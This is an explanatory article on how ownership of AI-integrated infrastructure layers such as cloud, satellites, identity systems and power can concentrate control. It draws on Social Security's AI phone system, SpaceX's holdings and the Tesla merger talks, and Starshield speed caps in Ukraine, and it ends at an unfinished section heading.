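# Concentration of power through AI-integrated infrastructure with weak public control

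## What an infrastructure stack is and how control of it becomes power

Infrastructure is the equipment and services that most other activities rely on, such as power lines, telephone networks and payment systems. An infrastructure stack is a set of these services, called layers, in which each layer depends on others. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now part of these stacks in two ways. AI models need electricity, data centers and networks to run, and companies and governments use the models to help run other infrastructure by answering calls, checking faces, flagging suspicious claims and steering machines. When one company or government controls several layers, and the public can neither inspect its decisions nor refuse them, it may gain power that no single layer would give.

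Five layers matter here:

- AI models and the strategies behind them, meaning the trained systems plus their owners' choices about what the systems are for and who may use them.
- Cloud and communication networks: the data centers that rent out computing, and the cables, satellites and masts that connect them to users.
- Robots and other connected machines, from tractors and trains to a document kiosk in a town hall, which run on software that someone else may be able to change or lock.
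- Electricity, including the rules that settle who gets connected to the grid.
- Identity systems, the databases and checks through which people prove who they are.

The layers of an infrastructure stack often depend on each other, even though the word "stack" suggests a pile with electricity at the bottom. A data center needs the grid, and the grid's operators need computers and communication links to keep it in balance. Lewis and Petit, who work on critical infrastructure, describe how one breakdown can spread through such connections and grow into a larger crisis. An owner may hold one layer or several. Owning several layers that supply one another is called vertical integration, and SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, is one example.

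### One benefit payment, five layers

About 74 million people receive US Social Security benefits, according to KFF Health News. A worker who becomes too ill to work can phone to claim a disability benefit, but callers must now get past an AI phone system before they reach a member of staff. Researchers found that this system frequently misinterprets what callers say (Nextgov, *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find*, 2026). The worker could go online instead, but an online account requires an identity check that uses facial recognition. That check needs a phone or computer, a data center, a network connecting them, and electricity to power them all.

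AI can be used again when officials check the claim. In Britain the benefits department has used a machine-learning model since May 2022 to flag possibly fraudulent claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, according to Civil Service World's *Fraud and error*. A caseworker then reviews the flagged claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the department had that one model in use and four more in development or testing.

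A fire in South Korea in September 2025 showed how closely these layers depend on each other. It broke out in a room of backup power equipment at a government data center in Daejeon, and hundreds of public services went down, The Korea Times (2025) reported. Mobile ID functions that people use for internet banking stopped working, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (2025). The South China Morning Post published a photograph of a document kiosk in Seoul with an out-of-order notice on it. A fault in the electricity layer had spread through computing and identity to a machine in a public building. The president had to tell ministries to restore welfare support and passports first. AI played no part in the failure, but an agency that adds AI to its services makes them depend on one more component.

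A small database may be easy to move to another provider's infrastructure, but AI is much harder to move. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) explains that a cluster of computers for training models can draw hundreds of megawatts, so anyone who wants to move the work must first find a place with enough power, cooling and network capacity.

Privately owned clouds have the same weakness. In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main power feed to one of Google's London data centers, disrupting banks, courts and hospitals for about six hours (Haranas, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, 2026). The next month, a defect in one group of Microsoft's servers disrupted email, video meetings, the company's AI assistant, device management and security tools all at once (Microsoft, *Post Incident Report*, 2026). The outage affected businesses, hospitals, courts and airlines in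 at least 74 countries, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026).

Those servers are an example of a control point, a place in a layer from which someone can slow, change or stop the service for others. The stoppage at Microsoft was unintentional, but someone who controls such a point could halt as many services on purpose.

### Withdrawing a service, setting its terms, seeing what users do

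Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe two ways such a position turns into power. They studied the internet and the messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers. Networks like these tend to grow lopsided because newcomers connect to the hubs that already have the most connections, until most traffic passes through a few places. A state with legal authority over a hub can then shut others out of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else.

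Withdrawing service is effective because hubs are so hard to leave. Even a rival with a better service has to persuade a large number of users to move at the same time. The threat of withdrawal will often be enough, and then there is no outage for outsiders to notice.

Observing what users do attracts even less attention. An identity system can record which services a person opens and when, and a cloud company can see how much computing a customer buys. An owner could use this information directly, or to work out whom a threat would hurt most.

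Holding the hub isn't enough, though, because the power it gives depends partly on the law around it. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States and its allies could both monitor financial messaging and exclude other states from it. On the internet, the United States could only monitor, because it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand other states' exclusion.

An owner who keeps a service running has a good deal of ordinary business power in setting its terms, which is less drastic than withdrawing the service but more than merely watching it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes infrastructure as a gatekeeping layer that determines what people can build with AI, who can build it and on what conditions. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations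 when OpenAI changed the connection points through which other programs reached its GPT-3.5 model.

AI developers are subject to this power too. The same Brookings commentary estimates that three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI got computing at a fraction of the usual cost in its early partnership with Microsoft, and in return committed to billions of dollars of cloud spending and gave up a share of its future revenue. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the technology's supply chain, measures concentration in every layer on one index and finds that it rises toward the raw materials. At that end, control often lies with a country that has a near-monopoly on refining and sets its terms through export licenses instead of prices.

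All of this would hold for an owner of one layer, but controlling several layers together can give more power than the same layers would give in separate hands. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains why with a formal model that builds on Albert Hirschman's work from 1945. In the model, buyers can cheat their suppliers, and suppliers can refuse to deal with a cheat ever again. V(A,B) is the value to a buyer of continuing to deal with suppliers A and B, and V(B) is the value of continuing with B alone. If the suppliers act separately, a buyer who cheats A loses V(A,B) − V(B). If someone coordinates them so that both cut off a buyer who cheats either, the buyer loses all of V(A,B). Clayton and colleagues call this a joint threat, and they prove that a dominant country never does worse by joining together every threat it can. The most useful inputs for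 joint threats are widely used, valuable to the buyer and hard to replace. Cloud computing and identity checks seem to fit that description.

The coordinator in the model is a state, so applying the result to a company is an analogy, though a fairly natural one, because a company that owns both suppliers doesn't need to coordinate separate firms. More surprisingly, the buyers in the model agree to the arrangement. A joint threat makes cheating less attractive, so suppliers can safely accept larger orders. This creates value, and the dominant country takes some of it as payments or concessions. Customers can benefit in much the same way from a bundle of layers under one owner. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) grants that such concentration can support innovation and spread advanced capabilities, but warns that public institutions and governments may find the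 resulting dependence difficult to escape.

### What AI adds

Companies and states held control points long before AI. AI changes how much an owner can do with them and how many people that takes.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them requires repeatedly sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. An organization that held many layers of the stack used to need many people to make the decisions, such as clerks who read the files and operators who chose which account to close. These people were slow and expensive, but they could also object, stall or talk to a journalist. An AI system can compare records from several linked services, make a decision and pass it to the next system with far fewer staff. This extends the owner's reach and leaves fewer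 people in a position to refuse.

Evidence from Social Security partly supports this argument about what is possible, but also complicates it. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Social Security Has Slashed 14% of Its Workforce Since Early 2025* that the agency has cut 8,000 jobs since January 2025, or 14% of its workforce, leaving it with the fewest employees since 1967. It brought in the AI phone system around the same time. In the first half of 2025, people filed 7% fewer disability claims than a year earlier, according to an Urban Institute analysis described in Fortune (2026). The phone system may have contributed to the drop, but the agency also had fewer people to answer calls and was routing callers to field offices that couldn't help them, and the 7% figure doesn't separate these causes.

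The agency didn't necessarily gain more control over its own systems, either. Cuts to its technology staff led to longer and more frequent outages, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Needs to Address the Trump Administration Turmoil*. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. The officials who wanted a smaller agency got one, but claimants who couldn't get through to a person lost some control over their own affairs, whether or not anyone intended it.

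### Cutoff loss

Cutoff loss is a rough measure of dependence for comparing cases. It is the loss per day without a service multiplied by the number of days it takes to replace that service.

New Relic's survey estimate, quoted by Haranas, is that a high-impact business outage costs an average of $1.85 million an hour, which gives some idea of the daily loss from a cutoff. A cutoff differs from an outage in how long it lasts. During an outage the supplier works to restore the service, as Microsoft did in a little more than a day. After a cutoff the customer has to find or build another service, which can take months.

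In a hypothetical example, an agency rents a cloud service and an identity service. Losing the cloud service costs it $2 million a day, and a replacement takes 90 days, so the cutoff loss is $180 million. Losing the identity service costs $1 million a day for 60 days, or $60 million. If the two losses came years apart, each while the other service was still working, they would total $240 million.

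Now suppose one owner withdraws both the cloud and the identity service on the same day, and the agency has to build its new identity service on its new cloud. Work on the identity service can't start until day 90 and finishes on day 150. The agency goes without identity checks for 150 days instead of 60, which costs $150 million. With the $180 million for the cloud, the total is $330 million. The extra $90 million comes from the 90 days before work on the identity service could begin, at $1 million a day. Engineers call this an escalating failure, in which one disruption makes a separate disruption worse.

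The effect disappears if the agency can build both replacements at once, perhaps because it can borrow another cloud in the meantime. The total then falls back to $240 million. The effect can even reverse if the two losses overlap. Suppose both stop the same benefit payments, so that the missing identity service does no further harm while the cloud is down. If the agency builds both replacements at once, it loses only $2 million a day for 90 days, or $180 million. If the identity service has to wait for the cloud, the agency loses another $60 million while it finishes the identity service. The total is then $240 million again, because waiting adds as much to the loss as the overlap removes.

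| | Identity service must wait for the new cloud | Agency can build both at once |
|---|---|---|
| The losses stop different activities | $330 million | $240 million |
| The losses stop the same activity | $240 million | $180 million |

So whether an owner of two layers holds more power than two owners of one layer each depends on details such as the order in which a customer would have to rebuild. Rebuilding can be slow even when the government is in charge of it, as it was after the Korean fire. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 as a precaution. Officials first estimated that rebuilding the 96 at another cloud center would take at least two weeks, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). About a month after the fire, they had restored just over 80% of all the systems, and the mobile resident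 card was fully back only then, according to Asia Business Daily's *Over 80% of All Government IT Systems Restored After Outage*.

Cutoff loss is an incomplete measure. Daily losses rarely stay constant, since an office may manage with paper records for a week and then stop functioning. The measure also ignores the supplier's losses, since a supplier that cuts off a customer loses its business and probably frightens others. A large cutoff loss makes a threat possible without making it likely. It does affect terms, however, because a customer will accept bad terms as long as it would lose more by leaving. Exit is the practical ability to leave a supplier and keep functioning. Leaving usually causes smaller losses than a sudden cutoff, because a customer who chooses when to leave can build the replacement first.

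### Who can inspect, approve, refuse and reverse

Power over infrastructure is more worrying when outsiders cannot check it. Public control is the power of citizens, courts, legislatures or regulators to inspect, approve, refuse and reverse decisions about infrastructure. In any case, we can ask which of these four things they are able to do.

- Who can inspect the decision? Britain's benefits department released operational details of one of its fraud-detection algorithms only after years of campaigning, and then with heavy redactions in the parts about collecting, processing and sharing data, as Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports.
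- Who must approve it beforehand? This might be a regulator, a legislature or the voters of a town. If the owner's own board is the only body that has to agree, the public has no say at this stage.
- Who can refuse it and keep functioning? A disability claimant can't take the claim to a rival agency, so refusal means something only if there is another way in, such as a staffed office. Biometric Update's *Social Security Administration’s digital wall will deny access to beneficiaries* describes an agency that is moving behind digital identity checks while it shrinks its field offices.
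- Who can reverse it afterwards? A court may have the authority to order a change, but if the replacement takes 150 days to build, the order will do little for anyone in the meantime.

The answers can differ within a single case. For example, an auditor may be able to inspect a system but not stop it. Government ownership doesn't guarantee public control either, since a ministry can be as closed as a company. The question about reversal also bears on whether control could become permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish that it could.

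Where the answers are weak, hard limits, local consent and repair rights can strengthen them. A hard limit is a binding rule that forbids a kind of ownership or use, whatever its claimed benefits. Local consent requires the approval of the affected community before anyone may build or use infrastructure. A repair right is an owner's legal and technical ability to diagnose, fix, modify and run a machine without its maker's permission.

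## SpaceX, xAI and Tesla: many layers under one owner

SpaceX began as a rocket company. It now also owns a satellite internet network, AI models, data centers, a social network and a coding tool. Its founder, Elon Musk, controls it and also runs Tesla, which makes electric cars and large batteries and is developing humanoid robots. In the autumn of 2026, the two companies discussed a merger that would have put nearly every layer of an infrastructure stack under one owner. On December 7, they announced that the talks had failed.

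### What the two companies own

SpaceX acquired its AI business by taking over xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026. xAI had itself taken over X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors that preceded the company's first public share sale in June. Around the time of that sale, SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, for $60 billion, according to the broker XTB (2026).

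The following businesses already operate:

- Rockets. SpaceX made roughly half of the world's orbital launches in 2024. In October 2026, while a competing American rocket called Vulcan couldn't fly, the US Space Force moved six national security launches to SpaceX, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Returns to Profitability With $4.4 Billion Third Quarter* (2026).
- Satellites. Starlink, the internet service, had 13.6 million subscribers by October, up from about 10.3 million in the first quarter. Armed forces use it as well, and SpaceX has restricted its service in Ukraine.
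- Data centers. The Colossus and Colossus II sites, which xAI built around Memphis and powers partly with its own gas turbines, hold the chips that train and run AI models.
- AI models and accounts. xAI makes the Grok models. X has hundreds of millions of user accounts and has been building a payment service. That brings SpaceX nearer to the identity layer, although an X account doesn't prove who someone is to a bank or a benefits office.
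- Machines and batteries. Tesla can update the software in its cars remotely. Its Megapack batteries store electricity for power grids and for data centers, including xAI's.

SpaceX's AI business has quickly become its largest by revenue. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that it took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $5.25 billion for Starlink and related services and $1.77 billion for rockets. The AI figure combines revenue from rented computing, Grok, X and Cursor, so it doesn't measure how many people use Grok.

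SpaceX does not control every layer. It buys its AI chips from other companies and needs far more electricity than it can make, so at those two layers it is an ordinary, though very large, customer. Its third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists getting enough power and enough chips among the things it may fail to do.

Musk has plans that would fill some of the gaps, but he has not yet carried them out. Terafab is a project to make chips, and SpaceX wants to put AI computers on satellites and launch them with its own rockets. Musk told investors in August that the company would have up to 10 gigawatts of computing power by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). That would be enough for dozens of today's large training clusters. Tesla's Optimus robots are also not yet a product that other people's work depends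 on.

Some of these plans need official permission. SpaceX has agreed to buy radio licenses that would improve its Starlink phone service indoors, but the US communications regulator has to approve the purchase. Musk predicted that Starlink would carry most of the world's internet traffic, "at least in countries where we're allowed to operate." A country that licenses satellite services can refuse to let Starlink operate there.

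### Who can overrule Musk

SpaceX has two main classes of shares. A Class A share, the kind that the public can buy, carries one vote. A Class B share carries ten. Before the share sale Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which together gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). The sale added Class A shares and so diluted him a little. SpaceX reported the number of shares in each class on October 15, 2026, and the votes follow from that:

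| | Shares | Votes per share | Portion of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 8.25 billion | 1 | 13.4% |
| Class B | 5.33 billion | 10 | 86.6% |

Musk probably still owns 93.6% of Class B, since Gerut reports that an agreement bars him from selling any SpaceX shares until 2027. That Class B stake alone would give him about 81% of all votes.

Musk's position is even safer than that number suggests. Class B holders alone elect a majority of the board. Someone with just over half of Class B, which is less than a fifth of all the company's shares, could choose most of the directors even if they lost every other vote. *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026) reproduces a clause under which only a majority of Class B can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Fortune (2026) described a letter in which a group of fund overseers objected to this before the share sale, pointing out that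 Musk can lose his job only if he votes against himself.

SpaceX has also claimed "controlled company" status on the Nasdaq stock exchange, which is available to companies with one dominant voter and exempts them from needing a majority of independent directors. According to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*, its board at the time of the filing included Ira Ehrenpreis, who also sits on Tesla's board, and Donald Harrison, a Google executive.

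Musk has much less power at Tesla than at SpaceX, where nobody can overturn him. His Tesla stake was about 13% before a new pay package that could raise it to about 25%. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026) quotes a 2024 post in which he wrote that he wanted roughly 25% of the votes before he would build Tesla into a leader in AI and robotics. He described that share as "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned."

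Dual-class shares are common among technology companies, and Mark Zuckerberg also holds a majority of the votes at Meta through them. Investors who dislike the terms can sell. Starlink customers and the firms that rent SpaceX's computers have no votes, and for some of them leaving is much harder than selling a share. The listing did help outsiders by requiring SpaceX to publish accounts every quarter, so anyone can now inspect its debts and see how much it relies on its biggest customers. But this inspection happens after the fact and gives nobody outside the company a way to approve or refuse what Musk decides.

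### The case for combining the businesses

SpaceX describes itself in an investor notice (2026) as the only company building integrated infrastructure across space, connectivity and AI. It argues for buying xAI in its *S-1* (2026) on the grounds that reusable rockets and a satellite factory would let it put large amounts of AI computing into orbit quickly and cheaply. An AI company without rockets would have to buy launches from someone else.

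The general economic argument for common ownership is strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch costs SpaceX $20 million and sells for $70 million. Starlink can launch its satellites at cost, while a separate satellite company has to pay the extra $50 million and either pass it on to its customers or launch less often. Common ownership removes the markup on launches and leaves only the one on satellite service, so subscribers may pay less. It can also save time, because one management can move engineers, money and equipment between projects without negotiating a contract for each move. On an earnings call in August, Musk said that SpaceX believed it was building AI computing capacity faster than anyone else.

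But the same $50 million puts the other satellite company at a disadvantage. Amazon, whose satellites compete with Starlink, has bought launches from SpaceX. The saving that makes Starlink efficient therefore also gives its owner some influence over what competitors pay for launches and how soon their satellites fly. It is hard to remove that influence without losing the efficiency.

Companies can get part of the benefit of common ownership through contracts. Tesla sold batteries to xAI and put Grok in its cars while the companies had separate owners. When two companies share a chief executive but have different shareholders, somebody has to check that each gets a fair price. A merger removes that check and the delay it causes. The proposed computers in orbit give SpaceX a better reason to own everything, because the satellites, rockets and chips would need to fit one another. They are also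 the part of the plan furthest from operating.

### Starlink's profits and the $40 billion for chips

Musk's companies have a less obvious financial advantage. In 2025 the AI business lost $6.4 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, while Starlink made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion. An independent AI company with losses like that would have had to keep persuading investors to cover them. Inside SpaceX, Starlink's profit could cover part of the losses of an AI business that wasn't profitable yet.

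Starlink still earns most of SpaceX's operating profit, even though AI now brings in more revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Starlink and related services contributed $2.37 billion of the company's $2.79 billion operating profit, or about 85%. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on equipment and construction in the same quarter, and that its finance chief forecast $35 billion to $40 billion for the next. Starlink's profits are too small to pay for that directly, but they can make lenders more willing to finance it.

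In late October Musk announced that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt financing for AI chips. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *SpaceX secures $40B in financing for GPUs*, he credited revenue from Starlink and rocket launches and warned that most companies could no longer borrow for AI. MarketWatch's *Musk says SpaceX landed a $40 billion debt deal* (2026) reports that he also cited SpaceX's investment-grade credit rating, which means that rating agencies consider it fairly likely to repay.

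The deal is a lease, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX lands $40 billion GPU lease* (2026). An entity managed by the investment firm Apollo finances the chips, and SpaceX runs them and makes the payments. The chips should arrive in the first half of 2027. SpaceX didn't disclose the interest rate or the length of the lease, so outsiders can't tell whether it pledged any Starlink income to Apollo or whether that income only reassured the lender. The $40 billion equals a little more than four years of Starlink's operating profit at the third-quarter rate.

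Here one layer's steady customers help the owner expand into another layer without threatening anyone, unlike the joint threat that Clayton and colleagues model. If Musk is right that lenders have turned most other companies away, firms with only one layer will fall behind simply because they can't borrow, though he has an interest in saying so. SpaceX is not the richest competitor. *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips* (Hoffman, 2026) placed it between mature companies such as Google and Meta and startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

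The borrowing also makes SpaceX more fragile. Gerut quotes figures showing that analysts expect its debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. If the price of rented computing fell, the AI business would suffer, but the lease payments would still be due. When an owner uses one layer to support another, trouble in one can spread to the other.

### Renting computers to rivals

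SpaceX dominates launches, and no other satellite internet service is close to Starlink's size. But its AI model, Grok, trails the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most of the growth in SpaceX's AI business has come from renting out chips, a business it barely had a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Two of these competitors signed up as customers, Anthropic in May 2026 and Google in June.

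The Anthropic contract for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to *Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25B/month and other things hidden in the S-1*. That is $15 billion a year, more than the $11.4 billion that Starlink earned in 2025.

The rentals may be a sign of weakness. A company whose own models had enough paying users would probably want the chips for itself, as Anthropic evidently does. By renting them out, SpaceX helps a stronger competitor serve its customers and train new models.

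The rentals might also give SpaceX leverage, because Anthropic needs large amounts of computing that are hard to replace quickly. SpaceX could raise the price when the contract ends or decide to use the chips for Grok instead. It can also see how much capacity its rival buys. SpaceX owns Cursor too, which built much of its business on models from Anthropic and other developers. Anthropic may therefore deal with the same owner as a supplier, a competitor and a route to customers, and a dispute over one of these relationships could affect the other two.

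Comparing the cutoff loss on both sides shows how far that leverage goes. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the company would lose from a day without Colossus. It also rents computing from Amazon and Google, so it could presumably keep part of its service running while it looked for more. SpaceX would lose about $41 million a day in payments from Anthropic until it found another tenant. If that took three months, the loss would be about $3.75 billion, more than SpaceX's operating profit in the third quarter. Google and other customers would also have reason to wonder whether SpaceX would cut them off too.

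The rentals reflect SpaceX's weakness in models and its strength in computing. For now, both SpaceX and Anthropic would lose a good deal from a break. If SpaceX found more tenants, or if Grok improved enough to fill the data centers, losing Anthropic would hurt SpaceX less, while Anthropic might remain just as dependent on SpaceX. SpaceX's power over its rivals therefore depends on how easily it could do without their money, and in late 2026 it could not easily do so.

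### The Tesla merger talks

Adding Tesla would have brought cars, batteries and robots under the same owner as the rockets, satellites and data centers. On October 20, 2026, Musk told investors that a merger was a "good idea" and revealed that the boards had set up special committees to study it (Wheatley, 2026, *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*). A special committee is a small group of directors who negotiate when others on the board have a conflict of interest. Musk couldn't take part because he ran both companies.

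By the end of November the talks seemed close to a deal. *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance* (Dina, 2026) summarized a Wall Street Journal report that valued SpaceX at roughly $1.8 trillion and Tesla at around $1.6 trillion. SpaceX would pay in its own shares. Tesla's investors would probably want at least 20% above the market price, and the owners of more than half of all Tesla shares would have to approve the deal. SpaceX's shareholders might also get a vote, depending on the structure, but Musk could have decided that vote alone.

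The terms never became public, so any estimate of the effect on control is rough. At those values and with a 20% premium, SpaceX would have needed to issue about 14.5 billion new shares. Even if all of them had been one-vote shares, Musk's Class B stake would have carried about 66% of the votes in the merged company. Tesla's other shareholders would have lost their ability to outvote its chief executive. This might have mattered more for public control than any change in who supplied what to whom.

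Several governments could have objected. The deal would very likely have been large enough to need the European Commission's approval. China would probably have reviewed it too, because Tesla does a lot of business there and SpaceX works for the US military. In Texas, where both companies have their headquarters, the attorney general-elect threatened to scrutinize the deal.

None of them had to decide, because SpaceX and Tesla ended their merger talks. On December 7 both companies told the US securities regulator that they couldn't agree on price and other terms, according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). Each company dissolved its committee. One analyst cited by Dina had valued Tesla at $180 a share when the market price was about $400, which gives some idea of how much honest estimates could differ.

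The committees deserve some credit for walking away from the merger, because Musk had publicly favored it and his votes can elect every SpaceX director. But their job was to protect shareholders from a bad price, and neither committee was responsible for considering whether one person should control so many layers. A better price could revive the deal.

### Why merger law has trouble with this

Merger law could have addressed something closer to that question, but it works best when two competitors combine. Regulators often begin with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. If firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², or 2ab. A merger of two competitors with 20% each would add 800 points. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators can presume harm if a merger adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated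 market.

Combining a rocket company with a carmaker doesn't change the index, however large the two companies are, because b is zero in the launch market and a is zero in the car market.

Regulators can still challenge a vertical merger, in which one company supplies the other. They have to show that the merged company could withhold something competitors need and would gain by doing so. This is harder to prove than a jump in market share, and the savings from integration count in the merger's favor. A former Justice Department official told Gold (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*, that regulators tend to see vertical mergers as good for competition because they can make supply chains more efficient, but thought the legal risks to a SpaceX-Tesla merger were real.

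A regulator would probably have examined each link separately, asking whether SpaceX could keep Starlink from other carmakers, or whether Tesla could refuse batteries to other companies' data centers. Each answer might be reassuring, because another satellite service or battery maker could supply the product instead. But clearing each market separately can miss the extra exposure of a customer that needs several of these products at once.

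Purchases are also the main trigger for legal review. Starlink became the largest satellite internet service because SpaceX built it, so there was no merger to review. When SpaceX bought xAI, Musk already controlled both companies, so a regulator would have found no new controller. SpaceX accounted for the purchase as a deal between businesses under common control. Some critics propose separating the businesses, which would require a different kind of law.

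## The Starshield slowdown in Ukraine

Much of the Ukrainian army's communication runs over Starlink. In October 2026, Starshield, the military version of the service, began to drop its connection to Ukrainian drones that flew faster than 160 kilometers per hour (100 mph). Ukraine was using some of those drones to shoot down Russian ones. By early December, nobody had publicly established whether the US government or Elon Musk had set the limit.

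### Who runs the service and who pays

Starlink sends internet traffic through thousands of satellites in low orbit. Users connect through a terminal, a dish about the size of a pizza box. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025, according to a Reuters investigation published that July. Soldiers use them to reach their commanders and aim artillery, and drone pilots use them to steer their drones and watch the video feed.

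Starshield is the version of Starlink that SpaceX sells to governments, and the name covers both satellites and a service. The US government has bought some Starshield satellites outright, including a network of spy satellites, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Ukraine's Starshield service, however, runs on the same commercial satellites as ordinary Starlink. In a letter to Musk, Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, describes it as a service that the US government buys from SpaceX under a contract.

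Other governments pay for much of the Starlink equipment and service Ukraine uses. Poland said in 2025 that it had bought about 25,000 terminals and was paying to keep them connected, at a total cost of about $89 million so far. The Pentagon agreed in mid-2023 to pay for Starlink coverage in Ukraine, and the research firm Quilty Space valued the agreement at $537 million. Ukraine isn't a party to the Starshield contract as Himes describes it, so it probably can't enforce the terms.

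### How a speed limit disables a drone

A terminal needs its position to aim at passing satellites, and the network needs that position to assign the terminal a signal. Two positions recorded a few seconds apart are enough to calculate the terminal's speed. A terminal that has moved 500 meters in 10 seconds is traveling at 180 kilometers per hour, and a network with a speed limit of 160 can drop its connection.

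A terminal in a trench keeps working under such a limit, but the pilot of a fast drone loses video and control. Ukraine reported that its drones were stopping midflight and falling out of the sky, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*. Crews can stay connected by flying more slowly, but then an interceptor may not catch a jet-powered Russian drone, and attack drones become easier targets. An attack drone covering 60 kilometers needs 12 minutes at 300 kilometers per hour but more than 22 at 160, which gives the defenders nearly twice as long to shoot it down.

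Whoever sets a speed limit can therefore stop one use of the network without affecting the rest. SpaceX can also restrict service by area and refuse individual terminals.

### The restrictions of 2022 and February 2026

In late September 2022, as Ukraine pushed Russian troops back near the southern city of Kherson, Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage there and in some other areas, according to three people who knew of the order and spoke to Reuters. Staff turned off at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later took Beryslav and Kherson.

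The three people thought Musk feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons, a fear some senior US officials shared. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate but didn't specify any errors. A few months before the report appeared, Musk had written that SpaceX "would never do such a thing."

The argument that AI removes people who might refuse an order depends on people sometimes refusing. The order shocked some SpaceX employees in 2022, but staff carried it out, and the public learned of it almost three years later.

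The next restriction helped Ukraine. Russian forces had also been using Starlink terminals, although Starlink has no license in Russia. In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX limited service in Ukraine to an approved list of terminals, which cut off Russian units whose terminals weren't on it. SpaceX also cut the connection of terminals moving faster than a set speed.

### October and November 2026

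Relations between Ukraine and the United States were bad when the October cap took effect. President Trump wanted Ukraine to stop striking Russian oil refineries, which he blamed for high energy prices before the midterm elections. On October 10 he said that Ukraine should elect a new president, and Musk then wrote that President Volodymyr Zelensky had "gone too far," according to NV's *SpaceX restricts Starlink use on Ukrainian military drones, disrupting missions* (2026).

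Overnight on October 13–14, Starshield terminals began to lose their connection when moving fast. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Zelensky on defense technology, said that Ukraine had received no warning and that several missions had failed. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) reports that one commander released a video of two drones losing their connection as they climbed. Beskrestnov thought the timing couldn't be a coincidence, but NV noted that nobody had independently established a political motive.

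Ukrainian officials said the cap hampered interceptors as well as attacks on Russian supply lines. The number of people who died because of it is unknown. In a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), two senators later noted that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks while the restrictions lasted, but one can't tell from that figure how many Ukraine would otherwise have stopped. Ukraine also said its partners had failed to warn it of ballistic missile strikes on Kyiv that week, a separate problem that may have caused some of the harm in those days.

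On October 24, Zelensky announced that speeds were back to the level Ukraine needed. The defense ministry reported a stable connection at more than 400 kilometers per hour (Dysa, 2026, *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal, Musk says Kyiv violated terms*).

The relief lasted less than three weeks. On November 12, Zelensky reported new "systematic speed restrictions" along the front and in Russian-occupied areas (Cook, 2026, *Ukraine hit by new "systematic" Starshield restrictions, says Zelensky*). SpaceX denied making any change. Ukraine was already banned from using Starshield against targets inside Russia, and *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack* (Hourani, 2026) describes the new limits as partly extending that ban to occupied Ukrainian land. By late November the limits applied only over occupied territory, according to military sources (Myronyshena,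 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). Zelensky objected that this boundary partly recognizes the territory as no longer Ukraine's.

SpaceX's network enforced a speed cap in Ukraine in February, at Ukraine's request, and in October, without notice to Ukraine. Ukraine has good reason to want this control to exist, because without it Russian units could freely use captured or smuggled terminals, but it has no say in when the control is used.

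### Who decided on the October cap

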